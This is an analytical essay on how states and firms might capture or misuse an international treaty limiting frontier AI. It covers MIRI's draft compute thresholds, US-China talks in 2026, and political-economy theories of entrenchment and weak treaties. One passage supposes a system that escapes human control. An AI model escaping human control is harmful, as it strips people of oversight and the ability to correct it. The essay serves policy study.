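# Whether international AI treaties can be captured or misused by the states and firms they restrain

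## What would an AI treaty restrain, and what counts as capturing it?

In debates about AI governance, an AI treaty usually means an agreement between governments to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Supporters usually worry that developers are building systems that they may not be able to control, or that others could use to cause mass harm. No company or country wants to stop while its competitors carry on, and a treaty would let them stop together. But the governments and companies under restraint would also negotiate, run and interpret the treaty, so they could turn it to their own ends. As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits frontier AI, so the evidence on that danger comes mostly from theory, the record of other treaties and governments' existing AI rules.

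### What a limit would consist of

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft agreement with numbered articles and commentary. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligent AI, published it in November 2025. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone knows how to build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist. But a milder treaty would need many of the same parts, and the draft is specific enough to show who would hold which power.

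The basic limit is a compute threshold, which caps the amount of computation used to train an AI system. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and the computation is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps. Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Models that existed before the treaty could stay in use, but nobody could put more than 10²³ FLOP into training them further. The 10²⁴ ceiling is lower than what companies had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues count as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

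Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft limits computation instead, which is comparatively easy to measure. Any fixed limit becomes less effective over time, however. On the historical trend they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after four years a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one trained with 81 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues call this restriction controversial and normally a bad idea.

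The draft in effect requires a licence for training runs in the middle band. Before a run starts, the developer's government must report it to the treaty's expert organ and give the organ's staff access to all the training code and data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only methods on the expert organ's whitelist. A French or Indian company would need both countries' approval on the same terms as a Californian one.

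Controlling chips makes the thresholds enforceable, since frontier training takes thousands of specialised and expensive processors. The draft measures them against the H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone holding more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility, and each party would have 120 days to find and gather all such clusters on its territory. The limit is 16 because a cluster of that size can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but needs two years to reach 10²⁴. Private owners could keep their chips, but the chips would be monitored.

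The treaty would restrict states outside it more tightly than its parties. Only parties could own or operate hardware that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and sales of AI chips to non-parties would be denied by default. Chip transfers between parties would be approved by default, but transfers of chipmaking machines between them would require the unanimous consent of the treaty's governing council. The council could also cap yearly production of AI chips.

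Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Scher and colleagues propose many methods because they expect no trust between the United States and China: resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, reruns of declared computing jobs, interviews with researchers, asylum for whistleblowers, and the satellites and signals interception that states already use on one another. They also propose challenge inspections, in which a party requests access to a suspected site and, once the council agrees, the host must open it within 24 hours.

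Two organs would run the system. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. It would decide by consensus. It would set policy and the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the Director-General, who would head the second organ, the Coalition Technical Body. A treaty's technical body is the expert organ that sets thresholds, judges evidence or advises the parties. This one would keep the whitelist, coordinate monitoring and propose new thresholds, and each Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

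Under the consensus rule, a challenge inspection needs the whole Council's agreement, so either the United States or China could, on the text as written, block an inspection of a site on its own soil. As a partial remedy, the draft has each of the two countries run an independent verification effort. They, but not other parties, would have a right to everything the technical body learns, unfiltered.

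*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is related to MIRI's draft and has the same compute thresholds, but it puts quite different people in charge of them. It provides for a council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, deciding mostly by majority. A conference of all parties, with one vote each, would set overall policy. The agency would keep what it learned about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. Drafters can evidently choose what to limit separately from who decides, and most of the opportunities for capture lie in the choice of who decides.

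### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are far from agreeing to either text. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American officials now call AI of any ability "super intelligence", or SI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers more than the superintelligence MIRI wants to forbid. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

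In a speech in New York on 10 November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aims included rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same preview, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The incident channel was still not operational in mid-November, and officials were relying on direct contact between senior figures, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

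Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a Pacific trade summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke more generally about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out.

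Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow its AI development. At the summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that he told Fox News that same week that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the price of trillions of dollars in value. Bessent said the United States must stay ahead. In its published text, China calls for safety and human control but does not offer to slow its own development. Days before the meeting, Washington tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

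There is a dialogue, an unfinished hotline and an oral understanding about weapons. None of these limits how anyone trains a model, and they contain little yet to capture.

### What counts as capture

The idea of capture comes from the study of domestic regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry with political influence often does better to ask for a barrier against newcomers than for a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it.

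Stigler's argument made capture easy to suspect. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars had come to diagnose it much too freely, often on no better evidence than that an industry had benefited from a rule. Under the stricter test they proposed, anyone alleging capture must first give a defensible account of what the public interest required. They must then show that the rule, or the way officials applied it, shifted away from that and towards what the regulated party wanted. Finally, they must show that the regulated party acted to bring about the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

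A treaty is captured when a state or firm it regulates gets a rule written or applied in its own favor, undermining the rule's stated purpose.

The MIRI draft shows why the last condition matters. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under their draft, the owners could keep selling access to those models, but no newcomer could lawfully train a model to match them. The ban on designing better AI chips would also tend to preserve the lead of Nvidia, which designs the vast majority of AI chips. These are barriers to entry of the kind Stigler described. But the draft restricts training because large new runs might produce something dangerous, and chip design because more efficient chips would make secret data centres easier to hide. Nothing in it suggests that a company asked for either rule. Benefits like these are a reason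 to look for capture, and a reason for some firms to support the treaty, but they are not enough to meet the test. All three conditions could be met if experts had recommended a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer had persuaded negotiators to raise it to just above the compute used to train its own latest model.

The test is harder to apply to treaties than to domestic regulation. A domestic regulator is supposed to be independent of the industry, whereas states write treaties for themselves and all expect to benefit. Scher and colleagues, for example, openly defend the veto in the MIRI draft on the ground that no agreement can work without the United States and China, so the terms must accommodate both. Giving a great power a veto serves the treaty's purpose if that power would otherwise stay out, but undermines the purpose if it would have joined anyway. Outsiders will seldom know which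 is true, because a state willing to join without a veto has good reason to hide that. They can still check whether a term departs from an earlier draft, expert advice or the treaty's own preamble, and who pushed for the change.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a wholly new set of rules, from weak capture, which removes only part of the benefit of regulation. A weakly captured treaty could still be well worth having.

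Misuse, as distinct from capture, means using a treaty's powers, information or legal cover for an end outside the treaty's purpose. It can happen without any change to the treaty's rules. The MIRI draft would put American and Chinese inspectors inside other countries' data centres, with supervised access to training code, but would forbid them to carry data away. A government whose inspectors memorised a rival's methods and passed them to its own laboratories would be misusing the inspection. Capture and misuse can also occur together, as when a state lobbies for wider inspection rights because it wants to spy.

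### Where capture could happen

States and firms could capture or misuse a treaty at any stage, whether governments are writing it, officials are running it, or the parties are considering ending it. The examples below are hypothetical, since no such treaty exists, and most use mechanisms from the MIRI draft. Each assumes that the state or firm brought about the result through its own efforts.

| | Writing the treaty | Running it | Ending it |
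|---|---|---|---|
| **States** | A leading AI power that would have joined anyway holds out for a permanent veto | A Council member blocks a challenge inspection of a secret data centre on its own soil | A state that is ahead vetoes a relaxation which the technical body considers safe |
| **Firms** | A developer gets the threshold raised to just above its own newest model | A developer gets a risky method of its own onto the whitelist | A developer that lives off older, permitted models lobbies to keep the limits after the danger has passed |

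Capture can make a rule looser or stricter. The developers in the first two columns want more freedom for themselves, while the developer in the last column wants the limits to remain after the reason for them is gone, so a strict treaty may still have been captured.

Firms would also have to exert influence indirectly, because the MIRI draft gives no company a seat or a vote. A company that wanted a favour would need to win over the technical body or a government on the Council. Since the Council acts only by consensus, the company might need the support of both powers to obtain a change, but it could prevent one with the help of a single government willing to use its veto. A company that likes the existing limits would probably start with its own government.

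## Why do governments bind themselves, and whose options does that protect?

Governments usually accept a treaty's limits on their freedom because other states accept limits too, and this is the usual argument for an AI treaty. But a government can also have domestic reasons to sign. It may doubt that it will stick to its own policy, expect an opponent to undo that policy, or want to act without asking its legislature. The treaty then works as a commitment device, which makes it harder for the government to change course later. This shifts control over policy to the people who sign the treaty from others in the same country.

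### Governments that do not trust themselves

A government faces time inconsistency when the policy it thinks best in advance is not the one it will want to follow when the time comes. Kiesow Cortez's *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements* explains this with the standard example, monetary policy. A government does best with low inflation, so it promises low inflation. But once firms and workers have set their prices and wages on that basis, a burst of easy money would create jobs and win votes. Firms and workers expect this, so they disbelieve the promise and raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets inflation anyway. Many governments solved this problem by handing monetary policy to an independent central bank. Giving up that power got them the low inflation they could not get while they held it.

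A government trying to limit AI could face the same difficulty, even without a race with other countries. Suppose it announces that it will refuse permission for any training run above a certain size. Developers may expect ministers to relent rather than leave billions of dollars' worth of equipment idle, so they build the data centres anyway, which makes refusal harder. The government ends up approving runs it had hoped nobody would plan.

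A national regulator could in principle supply the missing resolve. In *Locking in Democracy*, the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg explains why a government might look abroad instead. A legislature can intimidate its own judges or change what cases they may hear, and a determined majority can bully or capture a national agency, but neither has much hold over an international body. A treaty also continues to bind the state when its government changes. Communist Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a dam together, and their successors later disputed the agreement. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that it still held, although communism had collapsed and Czechoslovakia no longer existed.

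In Ginsburg's account, international commitments work by producing information, by penalising broken promises, or by taking the decision away from the government. The treaty behind the International Whaling Commission provides figures on whale numbers and catches, which environmentalists can use to check on their own government. The World Trade Organization can authorise retaliation against a country that breaks its rules, so an exporter knows that its government has something to lose by reneging. When Argentina tied its peso to the dollar, it left its monetary policy to American officials who had no reason to think about Argentine elections. That arrangement was credible while it lasted, but Argentina abandoned it in the crisis of 2002.

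The MIRI draft would rely mostly on the second and third of these. A country that left would lose its normal access to AI chips. A developer in California would have less reason to bet that Washington would give way if Chinese inspectors could still refuse the training run. The draft offers less to citizens who want to check on their own government, because only the United States and China would have a right to everything the technical body learns. They would depend largely on what governments chose to release.

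### Binding a successor

A government that is sure of its own resolve may still worry about the next government's. Entrenchment means using a commitment to protect a government's preferred policy or powers from later opponents, and simple arithmetic shows when it is worthwhile.

Suppose a government values a policy at 10, and values the freedom it would lose by signing a treaty to protect that policy at 3. With probability *p*, it will lose office to an opponent who would scrap the policy. Without the treaty, the policy survives only if the government stays in office, so not signing is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) on average. With the treaty, the policy survives either way, so signing is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Signing is therefore better when *p* is above 0.3. A government with a one-in-five chance of defeat should keep its freedom, and one with an even chance should sign.

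These illustrative numbers assume that the opponent will keep the treaty. If there is only a 60% chance of that, the expected gain from signing falls from 10*p* to 6*p*, and signing is worth a cost of 3 only if the government is more likely than not to lose office. If the opponent is less than 30% likely to comply, signing is not worth it even for a government that is certain to lose.

In the AI case, the government would be a cautious administration and the opponent a permissive one that wanted to let its companies train larger models. Under the MIRI draft, the permissive successor could not lawfully raise the compute threshold by itself, since China could veto the change. An American president would in effect have given Beijing a say over what the next president may allow. Ginsburg thinks international law makes sense for people who distrust their compatriots more than they distrust outsiders.

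### The European Convention on Human Rights

The best-known evidence for entrenchment comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, which now lets individuals take their own governments to a court in Strasbourg. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik studied the treaty's negotiations in 1949–50 to find out why any government would set up an international court solely to restrain what it did at home.

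The convention's force depended on whether every member had to accept the court's jurisdiction and whether every member had to let individuals bring complaints. Moravcsik counted a government as a supporter of binding enforcement only if it wanted both to be compulsory. He then sorted the countries by how long they had been continuously democratic.

| | Wanted both compulsory | Opposed one or both |
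|---|---|---|
| **New democracies** (since a date between 1920 and 1950) | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| **Established democracies** (since before 1920) | Belgium | Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| **Unstable or undemocratic states** | None | Greece, Turkey |

Belgium came round only late in the talks, Luxembourg abstained on some points, and West Germany took part without a vote. Even so, the most secure democracies in Europe sided with Greece and Turkey against a binding court.

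The new democracies had reason to fear that antidemocratic parties would take power legally. Hitler and Mussolini had both first come to power by constitutional means, and the French Communist Party was winning more votes than any other party in France. The convention's chief French advocate, Pierre-Henri Teitgen, asked whether fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the 1924 murder of the Socialist politician Giacomo Matteotti. Supporters expected a ruling from abroad to alert the public and rouse opposition at home, rather than lead foreign governments to intervene.

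Britain had no such fear, and its confidential papers show that the government saw only disadvantages in binding itself. A Foreign Office memorandum told the Cabinet in 1950 that the convention matched existing British law in all but a few trivial respects. Officials still warned that it would let "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type" bring cases. The Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, told his negotiators to veto a compulsory right of complaint even if they stood alone. Britain signed only once both clauses had become optional. It wanted the convention to protect democracy on the Continent, where it feared that totalitarian government would return.

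This counts against two other explanations. One is that great powers impose human-rights treaties on weaker states. Britain and the United States should then have led the effort, but Britain resisted and the United States was absent. Moravcsik also found no sign that anyone had used threats or aid to change another government's position. The other explanation is that established democracies spread their ideals by persuasion. They should then have been the keenest supporters of a binding court, and other governments should have changed their positions during the talks, but positions hardly moved.

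The study covers only 15 countries, and its internal records come from Britain, an opponent, so the evidence for the supporters' motives is what they said in public. It also classifies democracies by date, which puts Iceland and Ireland among the new ones with Italy and West Germany, though democracy was surely in less danger in the first two. Moravcsik concedes that his theory cannot explain why the court grew stronger in later decades, when western European democracies had much less to fear.

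Ginsburg's broader comparison of 181 national constitutions, nearly all of those in force in the mid-2000s, supports the same conclusion. Of the 58 written during a transition from autocracy to democracy, half put treaties above ordinary statutes, compared with 17% of those written in established democracies and 14% of those written in continuing autocracies. These percentages aren't adjusted for other differences between the countries, and Ginsburg acknowledges that new democracies may merely have followed a late-twentieth-century fashion.

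Moravcsik thought that any kind of government could use international agreements to protect any kind of policy. The monarchs of the nineteenth-century Holy Alliance used them against liberalism, and eastern European communists used the Warsaw Pact to help them stay in power. Mexico won few economic concessions when it joined the North American Free Trade Area, so many analysts concluded that its government mainly wanted to protect free-market reforms from later backsliding. He expected governments to bind themselves when they feared losing control at home, when foreign governments broadly shared their position, and when the agreement gave people at home a reason to keep the policy.

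For AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet. A cautious American administration could lock in a limit with China only if China wanted one too, and so far China has not offered to slow down. American administrations expect to lose office sooner or later, so they would have more reason to bind their successors than China's leaders, who face no competitive election. Autocrats can fall to coups and revolutions, as Ginsburg points out, but a Chinese leader who expected to stay in charge would need some other reason to sign.

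Conditions also change after a treaty is signed, and Ginsburg counts this among the drawbacks of locking in policy through international agreements. As power and technology shift, the parties gain more or less from a treaty than they expected. He cites the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who argues that states facing such uncertainty prefer short agreements they can renegotiate. AI changes faster than most things treaties cover, so states may insist on short terms or frequent reviews. An agreement that comes up for renewal every few years cannot bind a successor government for long.

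### Weak will or different preferences?

Entrenchment looks attractive in the European case because the opponents it restrained were would-be dictators, but an AI limit would more likely bind an elected government with a different view of the risks. The economist Dani Rodrik distinguishes commitments that correct a government's own weakness of will, as an independent central bank does, from those that lock in the preferences of whichever group holds power, against people who would legitimately choose something else. The first kind can leave almost everyone better off, while the second mostly transfers power from later voters to earlier ones.

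One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a government would still want the treaty if it knew it would win every election. The government in the example above would not, since it would lose 3 and gain nothing. A government struggling with its own weakness of will would still sign, because it wants to restrain its own future self.

Investment treaties show both motives. A bilateral investment treaty usually lets foreign investors take a government to international arbitration if its policies damage their investments. McWard and Park (2024), in *Divided We Fall, United We Prosper?*, argue that right-wing and left-wing leaders in developing democracies sign these treaties for different reasons. Investors trust a right-wing president not to regulate them heavily but worry about the next president, so the treaty is meant to bind a successor. A left-wing president signs to bind their own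 party, because that is the party investors worry about. In South Africa, the African National Congress signed most of its treaties in its first ten years in power, when it had little fear of losing office but needed to reassure investors about its own future policies.

If that is right, a right-wing president should sign the most treaties when the president's own side controls the legislature, because the opposition will not vote to limit its own options. A left-wing president should sign more when the legislature is divided, because votes from the right can make up for rebels in the president's party. McWard and Park found both patterns in data on 54 countries from 1975 to 2020. The treaties that their theory says are easiest to conclude also ended sooner, which they think was usually because a new agreement replaced the old one.

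The evidence is only suggestive. The results were less robust when McWard and Park counted ratified treaties instead of signed ones, but it is ratification that makes a commitment binding. Conservative presidents may also just like investment treaties and pass more of them when they have the votes, which would be a simpler explanation for the right-wing half of the pattern. McWard and Park reply that right-wing leaders in non-democracies would then have signed more of them too, and they did not. That supports their argument, but it does not show that elected leaders were thinking about their successors.

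Investment treaties lock in light regulation, and an AI agreement could do so too. An administration that disliked AI rules might sign an international standard that capped how strict national rules could be, which would also bind its successor. Such commitments can last for years after a country ends the treaty. Bolivia ended its investment treaty with the United States in 2012, but the terms protected existing American investments for ten more years.

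It is much harder to say which sort of commitment an AI limit would be. If a later government lifted it, supporters of the limit might see weakness of will, because ministers had given in to the prospect of quick growth when even their own voters would have wanted them to hold firm. The ministers might reply that they had looked at the evidence and judged the danger to be smaller. Both descriptions could fit the same decision, because people disagree about the risk itself and about how much risk to accept. With inflation, by contrast, most people agree on the goal and can see afterwards whether the government has met it.

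Supporters also argue that some mistakes cannot be undone. If a permissive government allowed a system that escaped human control, later voters could not reverse the choice, so restraining one government might protect the options of all those after it. The argument is strong if the danger is real and the limit roughly matches it. But if merely asserting a catastrophic risk were enough, any government could use the argument to justify binding its successors. A limit kept for decades would also deprive people of whatever benefits more advanced AI might have brought. The case for entrenchment therefore depends on how good the evidence of danger is, and on whether later governments can loosen the limit when that evidence changes.

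Entrenchment becomes capture when a government signing a treaty adds terms that protect its own position at the expense of the treaty's stated purpose. For example, it might exempt government laboratories because it expects to keep control of them. A sincere limit that outlasts the government that signed it is not capture, even if the next government resents it, because it still serves the treaty's stated purpose.

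### Do democracies in general behave this way?

*Domestic institutions and the ratification of international agreements* (2017) compares how often 99 democracies entered into international agreements between 1975 and 2010, and its results only partly fit the theory. Countries without an independent judiciary concluded more agreements, as one would expect if governments use them to gain credibility that their own courts cannot provide. But long-lived democracies also concluded more, whereas in Moravcsik's study new democracies were keener. Both findings can be true, because most international agreements do not let citizens sue their own government, and a secure democracy may sign many routine agreements while avoiding the few that would really restrain it.

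Other results fit the entrenchment explanation less well. Parties with clear policy programmes have the most to lock in, but the study found no link between such parties and the number of agreements. It also found no link with the number of veto players, the people or bodies who must consent to a change of policy. Kiesow Cortez had expected one, because a government's promises are easy to undo where there are few veto players, so a treaty should do more to secure them. Countries with majoritarian electoral systems, which tend to give one party full control, concluded fewer agreements than others. A successor in such a country can undo almost anything, which should make entrenchment more valuable. Perhaps a party that expects to regain full control one day would rather leave the powers of office intact.

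Parties may also have an electoral reason to leave a policy unprotected. Many politicians care at least as much about office as about policy, the only motive the theory has assumed so far. A popular policy helps them win votes when the other side threatens to abolish it. If a treaty already protects an AI limit, voters have less reason to turn out for the party that will defend it.

To add this to the earlier example, suppose holding office is worth 20 to the government, apart from the policy, and that settling the issue by treaty raises its chance of defeat by ten percentage points. Signing then loses the government a further 2, or 5 in total, so *p* must exceed 0.5 for signing to be worthwhile. The party that expects to lose has the most to gain from entrenchment, but it also has the greatest need to keep a popular issue. With an unpopular policy the effect can be reversed, since a party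 may be glad to tell voters that the matter is closed.

The European Convention does not test this objection, at least in Britain. Moravcsik reports that it did not come up in British election campaigns and that the public took little notice of the talks, so no party stood to lose a campaign issue. If AI limits become an election issue, however, a cautious party might prefer an ordinary law that its opponents keep threatening to repeal.

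### Getting round the legislature

A government may also want freedom from people who share power with it now. The German political scientist Klaus Dieter Wolf called this the "new raison d'état". Rulers traditionally invoked raison d'état, the interests of the state, against other states. In Wolf's account, governments bind one another to gain freedom from their own legislatures and publics. Ministers negotiate in private and bring home a finished text, and a parliament that wants to change one clause must risk the whole agreement.

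Moravcsik made the related claim that European integration concentrated power in national executives by turning matters that parliaments had traditionally decided into foreign policy. An executive that runs the negotiations controls what gets proposed and knows more than its legislature about what other countries would accept. It is harder to establish that governments sought this power, because they might have wanted integration for its economic benefits and gained power at home as a by-product.

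Whose options an AI treaty protects depends largely on a country's constitution. Ginsburg notes that in Saudi Arabia the executive can make treaties without legislative approval, while in Switzerland 50,000 citizens can demand a referendum on some kinds of treaty. American treaty-making lies in between. Compared with ordinary lawmaking, it strengthens the president against Congress and the national government against the states. In 1920 the Supreme Court upheld a treaty protecting migratory birds, although constitutional doctrine at the time would not have let Congress protect them by ordinary law.

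If an American president wanted to require licenses for large training runs but could not get a bill through the House of Representatives, a formal treaty would avoid the House. But it would need two-thirds of the Senate, which may be harder to win than a majority in both chambers. An executive agreement would not need that vote and would be much quicker, but it would also be a weaker commitment. Ginsburg argues that a difficult approval process helps make a commitment credible because it shows other states that the agreement has broad support at home. A president who avoids Congress may therefore sign an agreement that a successor can easily discard.

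Even a formal treaty would bind an American president's successor less firmly than the theory assumes. Ginsburg explains that a president can end a treaty alone, even though the Senate had to approve it, and that Congress can override one at home by passing a later law. A successor who favored looser rules would keep to an AI limit mostly to avoid the consequences of leaving, such as losing access to chips or seeing China start training larger models too. Less formal deals bind even less. Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen on human control of military AI needed no vote in Congress, and the next president could drop it without formally withdrawing.

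## Why do governments sign treaties they may not keep?

An incumbent facing an election may prefer a treaty that the next president can easily discard, because voters have a reason to care which party runs the treaty if it will survive under only one of them. Entrenching the treaty so that it binds every possible successor would remove that reason.

*The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models why governments sign environmental agreements they may not keep. Democracies have signed hundreds of these agreements, and most lack effective monitoring or enforcement, although governments do write sanctions into trade and arms-control treaties. In the model, a treaty is weak if its penalties are so low that only some future governments would keep it.

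### A penalty that only one party would respect

The model has a home country with two parties and a foreign country that is harmed by something the home country does. In an AI version, the home country might let its companies train very large AI systems. Everyone at home would lose something by stopping, so nobody there would stop without a treaty. The cautious party minds this loss less than the median voter, whose vote decides the election, and the permissive party minds it more.

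The incumbent party first negotiates a treaty with a foreign government that requires the home country to stop and sets a penalty for not stopping. Because the two governments can pay each other, they choose the penalty that gives them the largest combined payoff, including whatever the incumbent gains from staying in office. In the election that follows, voters can work out what each party would do about the treaty, but they also respond to unpredictable swings in popularity on other issues. The winner then either keeps the treaty or breaks it and takes the penalty, which the foreign government is certain to impose.

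Suppose that the cautious party loses 2 by keeping the treaty, the median voter loses 3 and the permissive party loses 6. The table shows what happens at different penalties for breaking it. The cautious party is indifferent at a penalty of 2 and, by assumption, keeps the treaty, while the permissive party is indifferent at 6 and, by assumption, breaks it.

| Penalty | Cautious party | Permissive party | Median voter's cost if the cautious party wins | Median voter's cost if the permissive party wins |
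|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks it | Breaks it | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Keeps it | Breaks it | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Keeps it | Breaks it | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | Keeps it | Breaks it | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | Keeps it | Keeps it | 3 | 3 |

With a penalty of 1 or 8, the parties would behave identically, so the treaty would give voters no reason to prefer either one. Both incumbents want a treaty weak enough that the permissive party would break it, but they prefer different penalties. With a penalty of 4, the median voter is better off by 1 if the cautious party wins. A cautious incumbent would prefer a penalty of 6, the highest that its rival would defy, because the voter is then better off by 3 if the cautious party wins. A permissive incumbent would choose 2, the lowest penalty that the cautious party would respect, because the voter would then rather break the treaty.

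Whether the two governments sign the weak treaty depends on how much the incumbent values office. Suppose office is worth 20, the election would otherwise be even, and the incumbent's chance of winning rises by ten percentage points for each unit the voter is better off with it in office. The limit is worth 5 to the foreign country, which neither gains nor loses by imposing the penalty, and a cautious incumbent loses 2 from the limit. If they sign a strong treaty, which both parties would keep, the two governments together get 5 − 2 from the limit and half of 20 from the election, or 13. If they sign a weak treaty with a penalty of 6, which only the incumbent would keep, the incumbent wins 80% of the time and their expected payoff is 0.8 × (3 + 20) − 0.2 × 6 = 17.2, so they choose the weak treaty. For the foreign country and the median voter together, however, the strong treaty is worth 2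 and the weak one only 0.4.

### Too many treaties, and too much in them

If the limit is worth only 1 to the foreign country, less than anybody at home would lose by it, it is best to have no treaty. Without one, the two governments can expect 10, from the incumbent's even chance of staying in office. With a penalty of 6 they can expect 14, so the cautious incumbent signs a treaty anyway. Battaglini and Harstad found that whenever office is valuable enough, both kinds of incumbent sign a treaty and always make it weak. If incumbents did not care about office, or could not affect the election, they would sign a strong treaty or none.

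Weak treaties also tend to promise too much. When negotiators can choose how deep the cuts should go, they know that the permissive party may win and make only some of them. They therefore ask for deeper cuts than they would if they expected full compliance, so that the average cut comes out about right. The more an incumbent values office, the wider the gap between what the treaty promises and what a permissive successor delivers. Negotiators might therefore set a strikingly low compute threshold in an AI treaty partly because they expect a later government to ignore it.

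Technology that makes a limit cheaper to keep can replace part of the penalty. In the example, a penalty of 2 combined with technology that saves everyone 4 would separate the parties just as a penalty of 6 does. Penalties such as trade restrictions hurt both countries, and a weak treaty may well trigger them, so incumbents may buy technology that costs more than it saves to avoid that loss. If the penalty is a payment that benefits the foreign country, incumbents may invest too little in technology. In a version of the model where outside forces such as bad publicity set the penalty, making it harsher may achieve nothing, because the incumbent can cut its technology spending enough to keep the treaty weak.

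This part of the theory applies poorly to AI. Cleaner energy makes a climate target easier to meet without defeating its purpose. The nearest equivalent for a compute threshold would be methods that produce more capable models from permitted training runs, which would undermine the threshold. Governments could still subsidise new uses for existing models.

### Signing for show

Battaglini and Harstad's main example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. American negotiators had planned to promise that emissions in 2008–12 would be no higher than in 1990. Vice President Al Gore then took charge and pushed them to accept a 7% cut, which the Senate was very unlikely to approve. A senior official later told researchers that Gore, who planned to run for president in 2000, expected climate policy to win votes. George W. Bush won that election and dropped the plan to ratify. Canada's Liberal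 government accepted a 6% cut without trying to win over its opponents, and the Conservatives ignored the target after taking office in 2006. In New Zealand and Australia, conservative governments negotiated the treaty and Labour governments ratified it.

Political parties that disagreed about climate change would have produced much the same sequence even if nobody had planned the treaty around an election. Only the American case has evidence about motive, and that evidence is anonymous. The American case also departs from the model, because Gore could show voters where he stood by signing a treaty that might never take effect, without a carefully chosen penalty. The United States signed eleven agreements between 1989 and 2011 that it failed to ratify.

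*The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024), a survey of research on international cooperation, cites evidence that governments are less likely to conclude an agreement when a national election is approaching. Rich countries also ratify less before elections, while developing countries often ratify more, perhaps because ratifying brings them foreign support they can show to voters.

The statistical evidence is also mixed. Using data on 31 environmental treaties and 151 countries, Battaglini and Harstad found that democracies were more likely to sign within five years of a treaty's opening, which fits their theory but also several others. They then used seven air-pollution treaties to test their prediction that signing does less to cut emissions in democracies. Simple comparisons showed the opposite, but the predicted pattern appeared once they controlled for fixed differences between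 countries. They present this work as a first look, and they did not measure how large any treaty's penalties were.

If an incumbent lowered an AI treaty's penalty to win an election, that would be capture. But governments also accept low penalties because their partners refuse higher ones, so a low penalty alone would not show a government's motive.

### The first deal as a starting point

New governments often reopen their predecessors' agreements instead of breaking them. Britain's Labour Party took office in 1974 promising to renegotiate the terms on which the Conservatives had joined the European Economic Community the year before, and it won concessions. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018) models what happens when both sides expect this.

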